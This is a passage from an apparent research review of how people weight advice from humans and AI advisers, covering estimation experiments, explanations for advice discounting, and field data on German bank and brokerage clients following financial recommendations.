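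People gave advisers described as experts more weight, but arguably far too little. The 0.48 they gave is close to the benchmark for peers, but well below the 0.8 that the expert in the earlier worked example deserved. It is unclear whether people distinguish a poor adviser from an unknown one. The main regression showed a small difference, but the discussion in the same paper treats the two as equal and suggests that people are wary of any adviser who might be bad.

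The average age of the sample, the proportion of women and the individualism of the country did not predict the weight of advice. Schultze and Chen object that the studies used different tasks and incentives, which could hide a real difference between countries, and their own experiment found such a difference. It also did not matter whether judges had one adviser or several, or whether they could decline to see the advice, but fewer than 6% of the studies tested either. Payment for accuracy seemed to matter until Bailey and colleagues accounted for the adviser's description and the type of question. They left the actual accuracy of the advice out of the main model because they could code it for only 35% of the results.

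The pooled weight is clearly above the often repeated 20% to 30%, partly because the lower figure applies to advisers who are about as good as the judge. Schultze and colleagues note that highly competent advisers received about 50% weight in several experiments, including those of Harvey and Fischer and of Yaniv and Kleinberger. But adviser competence explains only a little of the gap, because the pooled weight is still 0.38 for neutral advisers, and 0.35 if the question also has a definite right answer, like a date or a distance. The founding experiments were probably at the low end of the range. For an unknown adviser who is as good as the judge, the typical shortfall from 0.5 is therefore nearer 0.1 or 0.15 than 0.2 or 0.3.

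### Decline, adopt or compromise

The pooled average hides the same mix of people who decline advice, adopt it or compromise. In Yaniv's first experiment, 58% of the weights were 0.3 or less, 22% were 0.7 or more, and only 20% were in between. In Himmelstein and Budescu's two-step model, the average weight follows from three quantities:

average weight = share who adopt + (share who compromise × average weight among those who compromise)

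Suppose 40 out of 100 clients decline a recommendation, 10 adopt it and 50 go halfway. The average weight on the advice is 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.35. A new video then raises it to 0.45. The video may have persuaded 20 of the 40 refusers to go halfway (0.10 + 0.70 × 0.5). Or it may have left all 40 refusing, while the 50 who were already compromising went 70% of the way (0.10 + 0.50 × 0.7). Only the first outcome would help an adviser who wants to reach clients who ignore advice.

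A factor such as the adviser's competence can affect how many people compromise without affecting how far they move, or the reverse. When Himmelstein and Budescu applied the model to the data on European capitals, they found that outright refusals explained why people gave so little weight to advice close to their own estimate. The general tendency to favour one's own opinion appeared mostly in the compromises, where people stayed closer to their own estimate than to the adviser's.

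In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied the model to more than 100,000 judgments from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response, and full adoption was fairly rare. But studies and individuals differed widely, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. Schultze and Chen found the same contrast within a single experiment, in which German students most often ignored the advice and Chinese students most often averaged it with their own estimates.

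In this model, "compromise" means any weight on the advice between 0 and 1. A judge who moves from 200 to 205 on advice of 300 counts as compromising, and so does one who moves to 250. The finding that most people compromise therefore doesn't mean that most people average their own estimate with the advice.

### Distance from the first opinion

How much weight people give advice also depends on how far it is from what they already think. Yaniv tested this with 48 students and 24 historical dates, choosing advice that was on average 24, 50 or 94 years from the student's own answer. The more knowledgeable half gave it weights of 0.33, 0.27 and 0.17, so they trusted distant advice least. The other half gave it 0.44, 0.53 and 0.49, with no clear decline. Both groups were probably right to do this, because a large gap suggests the advice is wrong only if the person's own first answer is reasonable.

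Yaniv compared only three distances between the advice and people's own estimates, and even the smallest was fairly large. Schultze and colleagues varied the distance in small steps across six experiments and found a different curve. People gave little weight to very close advice, but the weight rose steeply as the distance grew and then declined slowly. Participants estimated distances between capitals in the first experiment and the calories in food in the second, with much the same result.

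In the first two of these experiments, people changed their answers by more the further away the advice was, even though they gave it less weight. For example, someone who moves 40 km towards advice 100 km away gives it a weight of 0.4. If the advice is 400 km away and they move 120 km, the weight falls to 0.3, but their answer changes three times as much.

An opinion's distance from a person's own estimate has a stronger effect when there are several advisers. In Yaniv and Milyavsky's *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, participants saw two, four or eight opinions and heavily discounted those furthest from their own. Dropping extreme opinions is a reasonable way to combine estimates, but these participants judged how extreme an opinion was by comparing it with their own first guess. Someone whose first guess was badly wrong would tend to reject the opinions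 that could have corrected it.

An adviser who expects to be discounted might be tempted to exaggerate. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, show mathematically that an adviser trying to steer someone towards a target should recommend a figure beyond it. If a client who pays 5% into a pension gives advice a weight of 0.3, the adviser would have to recommend 15% to get them to 8%. The distance effect suggests that 15% would receive somewhat less weight than a more moderate figure. The calculation also assumes that the client's trust is fixed, but a client who discovered the exaggeration would have good reason to trust the adviser less.

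### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Research on advice from machines began with two apparently opposite findings. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithm is more accurate than a human. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported algorithm appreciation: people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

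The findings are compatible, since people could start out trusting an algorithm and then lose trust in it sharply after an error. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, a 2025 paper on dishonesty, describes both attitudes as dependent on context and adds that aversion is often stronger among experts in the field. Himmelstein and Budescu's reanalysis of the data from Logg and colleagues complicates this, because both experts and laypeople were more likely to adopt advice outright when it came from an algorithm. The effect came from this initial decision, not from larger adjustments by people who compromised between the advice and their own estimate.

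Newer reviews cover far more studies but mostly measure preferences or attitudes. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. If responses are normally distributed, a random person responding to AI would be more favourable than one responding to the alternative about 44% of the time. The aversion varied with the field and with the label researchers gave the AI. Zehnle and colleagues argue that the aversion often results from how researchers study it.

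A separate meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, described by MIT Sloan, found that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for personalisation, such as forecasting a product's sales. Most estimation experiments use tasks of this kind, so they probably show people at their most willing to accept AI advice. Clients who think their circumstances are unusual may be less willing.

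### Measurements with AI advisers in 2026

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting experiment. Sixty-nine people on a university course played city managers who had to predict, for example, how many applications a grant programme would receive. After making a first forecast, they saw a recommendation that supposedly came from the city's own AI system ("enterprise AI"), an outside AI assistant ("personal AI") or a human expert. The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance. They then calculated the weight of advice in two ways and got very different results.

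| Adviser, as described | Weight fitted across all forecasts | Average of individual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The right-hand column averages the ordinary ratio for each person and then across people. The left-hand column shows the single weight that best predicts all the final forecasts, estimated by regression. The regression weights each ratio by the square of the distance between the first forecast and the advice, so cases where the two are far apart affect the result much more.

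Suppose one participant forecasts 290, sees advice of 300 and doesn't move, which is a weight of 0. Another forecasts 200, sees the same advice and moves to 260, which is a weight of 0.6. The average weight is 0.30. In the regression, the first case counts for 10² = 100 and the second for 100² = 10,000, so the fitted weight is 0.59. Handling extreme ratios differently, by contrast, made almost no difference to Liu and Sinchaisri's averages.

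The gap between the columns implies that participants gave advice more weight when it was far from their first forecast. Two things probably explain why this seems to contradict the slow decline that Schultze and colleagues found. People tend to ignore very close advice, which lowers the average of the ratios but hardly affects the regression. People who know little also tend to start furthest from the advice, and in Yaniv's experiment they gave distant advice about half the weight. The average of the ratios better describes how a typical person treats a typical piece of advice, while the fitted weight better reflects the largest disagreements, where following good advice improves accuracy most.

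Neither column shows that people trust AI more or less than a human expert. Enterprise AI comes first in one and last in the other, and the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The fitted weight for enterprise AI, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.79. Each adviser also appeared with different forecasting tasks, in the same order for everyone. The experiment does suggest that people discount AI advice about as much as they discounted advice in earlier experiments, since all three averages are close to the 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found for those experiments. When participants saw recommendations from both AI systems at once, their own first forecast kept a fitted weight of 0.35.

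A Korean experiment found a similar figure using a decision much closer to one a client would make. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each employee then saw either a fairly aggressive or a more conservative portfolio, both produced by OpenAI's GPT models in 2024, and could revise their own.

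Choi and colleagues found that 37% of the difference between the two recommendations reappeared in the final portfolios, on a scale where 0% would mean everyone ignored the advice and 100% would mean everyone copied it. About a fifth of the employees changed nothing. Nearly all the others moved towards the recommendation, and they went about halfway. Adding a short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference.

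This method separates the effect of advice from people's second thoughts better than the usual ratio does. Because chance decided who saw which portfolio, any difference between the groups' final choices beyond chance must come from the advice. But the 37% doesn't show that the employees gave the advice too little weight. The aggressive portfolio offered higher returns at higher risk, so the right choice depends on how much risk a person wants to take. The two recommendations also led to final portfolios with no detectable difference in return relative to risk.

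### From guessing numbers to advising clients

The pooled weight of 0.39 provides almost no evidence on whether clients respond differently to a leaflet, a video or a person. Of the 129 samples that Bailey and colleagues analysed, 111 received advice through a computer, 12 in writing, two by telephone, two face to face and one by webcam. Too few samples had contact with the adviser to test whether it matters.

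Real clients may also respond differently to a conversation than to a number on a screen. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), some participants discussed a donation with an AI chatbot or another person before making it, while others received no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups, including the one without advice.

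Most estimation experiments show participants the advice automatically, but clients usually have to do something to get it, and small obstacles can make them much less likely to do so. In another part of their experiment, Liu and Sinchaisri's participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's recommendation. They got it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten. Twenty of the 69 participants never got it in ten rounds. The weight of advice is undefined for people who never see the advice, so they don't lower the average.

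An anonymous adviser on a screen also has no history with the judge, whereas a client may have dealt with the same adviser for years. Yaniv and Kleinberger's results suggest that a few bad recommendations could undo a good reputation. But clients could also come to like an adviser and follow the advice more closely than it deserves. One-off experiments with strangers can't show which is more common.

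The largest difference may be that a date or a distance has a right answer. Yaniv cites a review by Kessler, who found that genetic counselling rarely changed people's decisions about having children dramatically, and that their earlier intentions best predicted what they decided. Yaniv counts this as advice discounting. But a couple who learn that their child would have a 25% risk of a disease may fully accept the figure and still want a child. They would have given the counsellor's estimate a weight of 1, yet their plans would look the same as those of a couple who rejected it entirely.

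## Experiments on why people underweight advice

Several causes could produce an average weight of 0.39, and they call for different remedies. If clients discount advice because they can't see the adviser's reasons, a clearer explanation should help. It would probably do little for clients who think they know better than the adviser, or who suspect the adviser is after a commission. Researchers have tried to tell these causes apart by removing or disguising one of them and checking whether people still discount advice.

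### The judge's own reasons

Yaniv argues that judges underweight advice because they know why they hold their own opinion but usually don't know why the adviser holds a different one. They weigh each opinion by the evidence they can see for it, so they favour their own. If this is right, people with no opinion of their own should treat everyone's estimates much more evenly.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, tested why people underweight advice by preventing some people from forming their own opinion. In their first study, 67 students estimated the calories in twenty foods. About half wrote down an estimate for a named food, such as an orange, and then saw estimates from five other people. The rest saw six people's estimates for "food D" and never learned what it was. These "blindfolded" students made more accurate final estimates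 even though they knew less, and two further studies found the same.

| Study | Average error of students who knew the food (calories) | Average error of blindfolded students (calories) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: students who knew the food gave a first estimate | 76.2 | 66.0 |
| 2: nobody gave a first estimate | 76.0 | 66.1 |
| 3: blindfolded students learned the food later | 78.2 | 63.9 before learning it, 66.2 after |

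In the first study, students who knew the food kept their own estimate in 52.5% of cases. They had six opinions, including their own, but were only about as accurate as the average of two opinions picked at random. The blindfolded students were less confident, and their answers stayed closer to the average of all six opinions. That average had an error of about 55 calories, smaller than either group's.

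In the third study, the blindfolded students first gave an estimate based on advice alone, then learned what the food was and could revise it. They changed about 80% of their estimates. Their confidence rose from 44% to 60%, but their accuracy did not improve. They still did better than students who had known the food from the start. An adviser could copy this order by showing clients what several experts recommend before asking what they have in mind. That would only help if the experts are good, because clients who haven't yet thought about the question are less likely to notice a bad recommendation.

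Hiding the food's name removes the judge's reasons, but it also removes the first estimate and any belief the judge has that they know more about oranges than other people do. The studies therefore show that having an opinion makes people use advice less, but they don't show why.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant Conservatism in Evaluating Communicated Information*, tested whether people favour their own opinions because they have good reasons for them or simply because the opinions are theirs. Participants gave an opinion, saw it next to another participant's and decided whether to revise it. On some questions, the researchers secretly swapped the two, so the supposed advice was really the participant's own answer. If good reasons explained the preference, participants should have found this advice unusually convincing. Instead, in all four experiments, they favoured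 whichever answer they believed was theirs. Time pressure didn't reduce the bias, so they probably weren't inventing reasons for that answer on the spot. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* describes a similar swap by Soll and Mannes, with the same result.

But the swap only works on people who don't notice it, and they probably had little reason for their original answer. A client who has spent months thinking about a pension may have better reasons for resisting advice.

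### Supplying the adviser's reasons

If people discount advice because they don't know the reasons for it, giving those reasons should increase its weight. In *The Effect of Intuitive Advice Justification on Advice Taking*, Tzioti, Wierenga and van Osselaer (2014) compared advice that the adviser justified by analysis with advice justified by intuition. People generally gave the intuitive advice less weight, although this depended on the adviser's seniority and the type of task. The kind of reason therefore matters, but this comparison doesn't show whether a good reason is better than none, because an appeal to intuition may put people off. In the Korean pension experiment, Choi and colleagues compared advice with and without a short explanation and found no detectable difference.

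In *Seeing Things Differently*, Kumar, Tham and Steyvers (2025) gave people a different kind of reason by showing them what the adviser could see. The 275 participants estimated the number of objects in a jar from a picture taken at one of five angles. Some angles are much better than others. Stacked thin disks, for example, are easy to count from the side but hard from above. After making a first estimate, each participant saw the adviser's estimate and the angle from which the adviser had viewed the jar.

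Participants gave the advice more weight when the adviser had the better view. People could recognise a better view, since 200 people in a separate experiment mostly preferred the angles that led to smaller errors. But even with this information, participants gave the advice less weight than would have been best. Conlon and colleagues' urn experiment counts even more against the idea that people discount advice because they lack the adviser's reasons, since people discounted their partner's draws even when they had watched the partner make them.

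Kumar and colleagues also varied the description of the adviser. Two hundred participants believed that the estimates came from a person and 75 that they came from an AI system, although all of them came from people in an earlier experiment. The average weight was 0.38 or 0.39 for the supposed human, depending on the shape of the objects, and 0.46 to 0.49 for the supposed AI. The extra weight made almost no difference to accuracy, as the theory predicts when the adviser is a peer. For each shape, average error fell by the same amount in both groups, to two decimal places on the study's logarithmic scale.

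### The first estimate as an anchor

An anchor is a number that pulls later estimates towards it, even when it is irrelevant. Judges might stay close to their first estimate because it came first rather than because it is their own. If so, someone else's number should influence them just as much if they see it first.

The blindfold experiment provides a check on this. Blindfolded students also saw one estimate at the top of the list, but it came from a stranger. Their final answers were on average 91 calories away from it and 84 to 89 away from the other five, so being listed first did not give an estimate more influence. Students who knew the food saw their own estimate at the top, and their final answers were only 27 calories away from it.

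The second study also allows a rough check of Schoeffer and colleagues' worry that asking people for a first estimate causes some of the discounting researchers measure. Students who knew the food but gave no first estimate had an average error of 76.0, compared with 76.2 for those who had given one in the first study. The two groups came from different studies and saw slightly different lists, but if writing down an estimate did much harm, the students who didn't write one should have been noticeably more accurate.

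Participants may have silently guessed a number and anchored on it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel reply that the leading theories of anchoring describe a single starting value, and would need extra assumptions to explain how people combine six opinions. That makes anchoring a more complicated explanation but doesn't rule it out. The swapped opinions are better evidence against anchoring, because people stuck to a number they had never produced once they believed it was theirs.

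Anchoring can also pull people towards advice. Schultze and Chen's participants moved slightly towards advice even when they knew it was a random number.

### Thinking oneself better than average

Many people think they are better than average at everyday tasks, and someone who believes this about a particular question will see a stranger's estimate as inferior. Modest overconfidence of this kind could fully explain the average weight people give to advice. If a judge thinks the adviser's typical error is 25% larger than their own, the formula for independent errors gives 0.39 as the right weight for the advice.

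If people misuse advice because they misjudge their ability relative to the adviser's, task difficulty should affect how much they rely on it, since people tend to overrate themselves on easy tasks and underrate themselves on hard ones. Gino and Moore (2007), in *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice*, tested this by asking people to guess a person's weight from a photograph that was either clear or blurred. Blurring made the task harder for the adviser too, so it gave participants no reason to rely more on advice. They still relied on advice too little when the photograph was clear and too much when it was blurred. A mistaken view of one's relative ability predicts this reversal, while anchoring and not knowing the adviser's reasons don't obviously predict it.

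Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel object that people's belief in their own superiority can't explain why they give good advice more weight than bad, or why knowledgeable people discount advice more. The objection seems weak to the extent that people can overrate themselves and still notice differences in the quality of advice and in their own knowledge. Someone who overrates their own accuracy by 25% would still give an expert more weight than a novice.

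People probably discount advice more on easy and familiar questions because they believe they are better than others at answering them, but this belief is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The experiments by Soll and Mannes and by Conlon and colleagues are stronger evidence against it as a full explanation, because people favoured their own information even when they had no reason to think it was better.

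### Confidence, power and financial knowledge

A client's confidence can rise for reasons unrelated to the question they need advice on. *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) examines whether power has this effect. In a survey, co-workers rated professionals with more power as taking less advice. People with more power also took less advice in an estimation task and in two experiments that made some participants feel more powerful than others. Greater confidence appeared to explain much of this relationship. In the last experiment, the more powerful participants were also less accurate.

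Schoar and Sun (2024), in *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs*, examined confidence in a setting closer to a client's. Their 2012 experiment collected 521 valid responses from people in the Boston area. Participants watched a four-to-six-minute video in which an actor playing a financial adviser recommended either index funds, which copy the whole market cheaply, or actively managed funds, whose managers charge more to pick promising shares. Most academic research favours index funds for ordinary investors. Before and after the video, participants ranked the importance of factors such as low fees and picking good shares, which gave each person a score from −4 (strongly for active investing) to +4 (strongly for index investing).

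In the 2025 revision of Schoar and Sun's paper, the average participant's score moved 1.34 points in the direction the video recommended. To measure excess confidence, Schoar and Sun compared people's ratings of their own financial knowledge with the ratings predicted by their results on an eight-question test. People one standard deviation above average on this measure moved 15% less. Schoar and Sun did not assign confidence at random, so something correlated with it, such as firmer opinions about investing, may explain the difference.

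Real financial knowledge had a more useful effect. The table covers participants whose starting view opposed the video they watched.

| Financial knowledge | Shift towards index investing after the index-fund video | Shift towards active investing after the active-fund video |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 2.8 | 0.85 |
| Lower | 3.3 | 2.3 |

The more knowledgeable participants accepted most of the better advice and resisted most of the worse advice. The less knowledgeable ones accepted both kinds and rated the two videos similarly. They hardly discounted the advice, and a more persuasive video would only have made them easier to mislead.

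The videos also affected which fund participants chose when they knew they might win $3,000 invested in it. Among those who had favoured active investing, 81% chose an index fund after the index-fund video, compared with 25% after the other video. Yet participants in general rated advice that contradicted their views about 0.6 points lower on a nine-point scale, so people can evidently follow advice even when they rate it less favourably.

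### Doubts about the adviser's motives

If people discount advice because they fear the adviser is misleading them, they should discount it less when the adviser has no reason to mislead them. Schoar and Sun tested this by randomly assigning participants to versions of their videos that differed in a short passage at the start. In some, the adviser said they earned a flat fee that did not depend on sales. In others, the adviser said they earned commission, and in the rest, the adviser didn't mention pay.

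In Schoar and Sun's experiment, beliefs moved 1.7 points towards the recommendation when the adviser earned a flat fee, 1.37 when the adviser said nothing about pay and 0.94 when the adviser earned commission. The same speech was a little over half as persuasive from an adviser on commission as from one on a flat fee. This gap was wider among people with less financial knowledge. Schoar and Sun suggest that these people know they can't judge the advice itself, so they focus more on the adviser's incentives.

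Trusting advisers less because they earn commission is sensible but crude. An adviser on commission who recommends cheap index funds is probably acting against their own interest, which should make the recommendation more believable. The main estimate combines both kinds of video, so we can't tell from it whether participants noticed this difference or trusted everyone on commission less.

In Jaquiery's timeline experiments, participants gave less weight to individual pieces of advice that they suspected were deceptive. Advice they rated as honest received an average weight of 0.60 in the first experiment and 0.51 in the second, compared with 0.32 and 0.29 for advice rated as possibly deceptive, and 0.18 and 0.06 for advice rated as deceptive. Participants were more likely to rate advice as deceptive when it was far from their own estimate, especially if it came from an adviser they had been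 warned about. This could be one reason people give distant advice less weight, but participants may instead have decided to reject the advice first and then called it deceptive to justify themselves.

Earlier versions of the experiment tried to create this suspicion by presenting one adviser as a member of the participant's own group and the other as an outsider, but participants didn't perceive the two any differently. The effect appeared only when the instructions included an explicit warning that one adviser might mislead participants. Most laboratory experiments contain no such warning, so active suspicion of a particular adviser can't explain much of the discounting in them. A general wariness that people bring from everyday life could explain much of it, as those who consider discounting rational argue.

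### First impressions of an adviser

An adviser's reputation grows slowly if people learn about the adviser only from advice they can check. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2014), in *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation*, studied what happens when people can't check all of it. Each of their 1,274 Australian participants watched videos of two actors playing financial advisers, who both gave advice on the same four topics. On every topic, one adviser was right and the other wrong, and participants chose whose advice they would follow.

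Paying off credit card debt and merging several retirement accounts into one were easy topics for most people. The other two topics, spreading investments across companies and choosing an index fund, were harder. The scripts in Agnew and colleagues' 2013 slides show why. Both advisers explain that index funds are nearly identical, but the bad adviser concludes that "you get what you pay for", while the good one concludes that there is no point in paying higher fees.

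Participants chose the right advice 83% of the time, but their opinions of the advisers depended heavily on the order of the advice. Some advisers were right half the time, giving good advice on an easy topic, then bad advice on both hard topics, then good advice at the end. Participants rated them about as trustworthy and competent as advisers who were always right. Advisers who did the reverse, starting with bad advice on an easy topic, were also right half the time, but participants trusted them less than anyone except advisers who were always wrong.

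*First Impressions Matter* (2018), the published version of the study, concludes that an adviser could exploit this by agreeing with clients on easy questions before giving them bad advice on hard ones. However, loyalty had a limited effect on choices, and it matters mainly when people can't tell which advice is right. In the early estimates from 2013, people were 4 to 9 percentage points more likely to choose an adviser if they had chosen that adviser on the previous topic, and 63 to 72 points less likely if the adviser gave the wrong advice.

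Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, ran a similar experiment with 2,003 people to find out how this happens. Suppose a client is 60% sure that an adviser is good. Good advisers give good advice 75% of the time and bad advisers 25% of the time. The client then hears four recommendations on topics they know nothing about. They can't tell whether the advice is good, so their confidence should stay at 60%. But if they assume that each recommendation is good because it comes from an adviser they already favour, the odds that the adviser is good triple each time, and after all four the client is 99% sure. A client who starts at 40% and assumes that each recommendation is bad ends up at 1%.

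Agnew and colleagues estimate that 63% of their participants learned in this biased way. They could not directly observe either this bias or which topics each person understood, so they inferred both from the pattern of choices using a statistical model. The model predicted choices better than one in which everyone learned rationally, and the results barely changed when they replaced the assumed 75% with 60%.

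Credentials can create a first impression too. Participants were slightly more likely to follow an adviser with a professional certificate (52% against 48%), and the gap was larger on the hard topics. But in an earlier test, Agnew and colleagues asked people to rate eleven credentials, and the second and third most popular were ones the researchers had made up.

These experiments show that first impressions of an adviser cause errors in both directions. A client may reject years of good advice after a bad first impression, or keep following bad advice after a good one. The experiments can't explain why people discount advice in general, because participants chose between two advisers and never weighed either against an opinion of their own.

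### Emotion and payment

In two often cited studies, emotion and payment affected how much weight people gave advice. Gino and Schweitzer (2008), in *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love*, showed participants film clips unrelated to the task. Compared with participants who saw a neutral clip, those made to feel grateful gave advice more weight and those made angry gave it less. Gino (2008), in *Do We Listen to Advice Just Because We Paid for It?*, reported that people gave paid advice more weight than free advice of the same quality. One explanation is that ignoring paid advice feels like wasting money.

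The reliability of these findings is uncertain. Between 2021 and 2023, journals retracted four papers that Gino co-wrote, on honesty pledges, authenticity, dishonesty and creativity, and professional networking, because of problems with their data. Gino denies falsifying data. Neither the two papers from 2008 nor Gino and Moore's paper on task difficulty was among the four, but that doesn't establish that their data are sound. Anyone planning to rely on these findings should first look for replications by other researchers.

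The payment effect has some separate support. In *Improving Judgement with Prepaid Expert Advice*, Sniezek, Schrah and Dalal (2004) reported that novices used an expert's advice more when they had paid for it beforehand. None of the four retracted papers involved these researchers. The emotion finding depends more on Gino and Schweitzer's own experiments, which matters for video tools that appeal to the client's feelings. Even if the effect is real, it would not help clients tell good advice from bad, since a grateful client would presumably give more weight to bad advice too.

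The evidence that overconfidence leads people to underweight advice depends less on Gino's work. Excluding Gino and Moore's experiment would remove the cleanest test, but See and colleagues' studies of power and Schoar and Sun's result on confidence would remain.

### What a better presentation could change

Clients discount advice partly because they don't know the adviser's reasons, and this is the easiest cause to address with a leaflet, video or conversation. The jar experiment suggests that people make some use of information about what the adviser knows. The pension adviser could show the client the income that contributions of 5% and 8% would produce, and which facts about the client went into the calculation. A client with a credit card debt could then see that the adviser had left it out. But explanations will probably remove only part of the discounting, judging by the urn experiment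 and the Korean pension study.

A presentation can also state more precisely how sure the adviser is, but people may misinterpret this. Jaquiery gave participants two advisers who were equally accurate overall: a cautious one who used only the lower two-thirds of a confidence scale, and a bold one who used only the upper two-thirds. Medium confidence was therefore a strong recommendation from the cautious adviser and a weak one from the bold adviser. Participants saw scorecards showing how often each adviser was right at each level, but the 33 people in the analysis responded to how confident the advice looked and seemed to ignore who had given it. They had no financial incentive to study the scorecards, so a larger experiment with payment might find otherwise. For now, it seems safer for an adviser to say "I am right about this in eight cases out of ten" than to rely on clients to learn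 what "fairly sure" means.

Low motivation may matter more among clients than among laboratory participants. Higher stakes did not reduce discounting in the urn experiment, but those participants had already agreed to take part and had the evidence in front of them. A client may never open an advice leaflet. A short video or a phone call could reach that client, even if it has no effect on someone who has read the advice and rejected it.

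People's belief that their own judgement is better is harder to change through presentation alone. Soll and Mannes's participants had accurate feedback about both themselves and the other source, and still favoured themselves. A video about the adviser's skill would give clients much weaker evidence. Asking clients to see expert recommendations before they settle on their own figure may work better, because it doesn't require them to admit that they were wrong.

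When an adviser has a conflict of interest, the remedy is to change how the adviser is paid. Schoar and Sun's advisers became considerably more persuasive when they earned a flat fee, with no other change to the video. If the commission stays, a more persuasive video could harm clients by overcoming justified doubts. Clients with little financial knowledge are most at risk, as they moved 2.3 points towards expensive funds after watching an actor for about five minutes.

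## Field records: what clients do with advice after they receive it

Bank clients in Germany carry out roughly 60% to 75% of their advisers' recommendations within a month. When a German brokerage offered free advice to customers who had not asked for it, about 95% never took up the offer, and most of the rest followed none of the recommendations. Both figures measure what clients did with their own money, but such records seldom show why a client did nothing. The client may have discounted the advice, forgotten it, lacked the money or had good reason to distrust the adviser.

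### Free advice for 8,000 investors

In 2009, one of Germany's largest brokerages offered free advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen customers, first by email and then by telephone if they did not reply. Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues tracked what the customers did next in *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (2012). A computer program designed a better diversified portfolio for each customer who accepted, and the brokerage took no commission on it. According to *Good Financial Advice* (2011), a shorter report by the same team, German shares made up 52% of the customers' original portfolios, and the advice would have cut this to 31%.

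LeCompte's *Impact of Free, Unbiased Investing Advice* reports, from a 2010 draft of the study, that 385 of the 8,195 customers offered advice accepted it, or 4.7%. Most of those 385 followed none of the recommendations, so at most 192 customers, about 2.3% of those who got the offer, acted on any of the advice. According to an average quoted in *Birds of a feather* (Stolper and Walter, 2016), customers who accepted had followed 25.4% of the advice thirty days later, on a measure that also lowers the score for purchases the adviser had not recommended. If the customers who declined the offer changed nothing, the brokerage achieved about 1.2% of the possible changes (0.047 × 0.254).

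Effort could explain part of this, since following the advice in full meant replacing about 75% of the average portfolio. But customers had already been turning over about 70% of their portfolios every year. More than a third of those who accepted traded against the advice, buying securities the program had not recommended and selling ones it had recommended keeping. Lack of money or reluctance to trade can't easily explain that. Active traders would make some of these trades out of habit, though, even if they had never looked at the advice again.

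Distrust is harder to rule out. The advice was unbiased, but customers had little way of checking this. LeCompte points out that the offer came just after heavy market losses, when confidence in brokers may have been unusually low. The trading records don't include customers' opinions of the advice, so we can't use them to distinguish distrust from attachment to their own choices.

### Records of bank meetings

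In the published version of *Birds of a Feather*, Stolper and Walter (2019) compared recommendations at a German savings bank with what clients bought in the 30 days after each meeting. Clients carried out 74% of the recommendations, and most of those who didn't follow the advice bought nothing. Hackethal, Laudenbach and colleagues (2018), in *Client Involvement in Expert Advice*, found a similar rate at a bank with branches across Germany. In the appendix to *Gender Differences in Financial Advice*, Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues report a lower rate.

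Clients outside the banks followed less of the advice they received. In *It takes two to Tango*, Stolper (2018) studied an advisory firm that gave households standard advice on retirement saving and insurance, with little risk that it would sell them unsuitable products. Two-thirds of the households ignored the advice completely. The rest had followed only about 17% of it after thirty days, according to Stolper and Walter.

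| Study | Who or what the figure covers | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Stolper and Walter | Recommendations in 2,378 savings bank meetings | 74% carried out |
| Hackethal and colleagues | Recommendations in 16,933 branch bank meetings | About 75% carried out |
| Bucher-Koenen and colleagues | 34,895 recommendations to bank clients | 62% carried out |
| Stolper | More than 6,000 clients of an advisory firm | About a third followed any |
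| Bhattacharya and colleagues | 385 brokerage customers who accepted advice | Fewer than half followed any |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | 8,195 brokerage customers who got the offer | At most 2.3% followed any |

The bank figures are high partly because they leave out suggestions that advisers replaced after a client objected. German law required advisers to write minutes of each meeting, and Hackethal and colleagues treat the final recommendation in those minutes as a consensus between adviser and client. Some recommendations also began as the client's idea. One client had found Nestlé shares on the internet and asked what the bank thought of them. Such explicit ideas account for only 3% of recommended purchases, too few to raise the rate much, but advisers also seem to adapt to clients without being asked. They were less likely to recommend the bank's standard funds to people who already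 held a lot of individual shares.

The bank clients also had less to do. They typically left a meeting with one recommended purchase, whereas the brokerage's customers had to rebuild most of a portfolio.

Price seems to matter as well. Buyers of a fund often pay a one-off charge. Bucher-Koenen and colleagues found that clients were 11 percentage points more likely to follow a recommendation when the bank refunded some of this charge. But the bank didn't grant these rebates at random, and clients who had already decided to buy may have been more likely to bargain for one.

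Stolper and Walter have better evidence that something other than cost affects uptake. The savings bank they studied assigned clients to advisers more or less at random within each wealth group. The advisers worked from standard portfolios and earned nothing extra for sales. Yet clients followed the advice in 79% of meetings when they matched the adviser on gender, age group, marital status and whether they had children at home, and in 66% when they matched on none of these. The gap narrowed to 8.8 percentage points after Stolper and Walter accounted for other differences between clients, advisers and meetings.

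Clients were probably more comfortable with advisers who resembled them, since sharing an adviser's age or marital status doesn't make a fund cheaper or give a client more money to invest. That comfort is a poor guide to whether the advice is right. Resemblance had no effect among clients who worked in finance and a weaker effect among long-standing customers. People who could judge the advice or knew the bank well apparently relied less on resemblance.

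### Refusals that make sense

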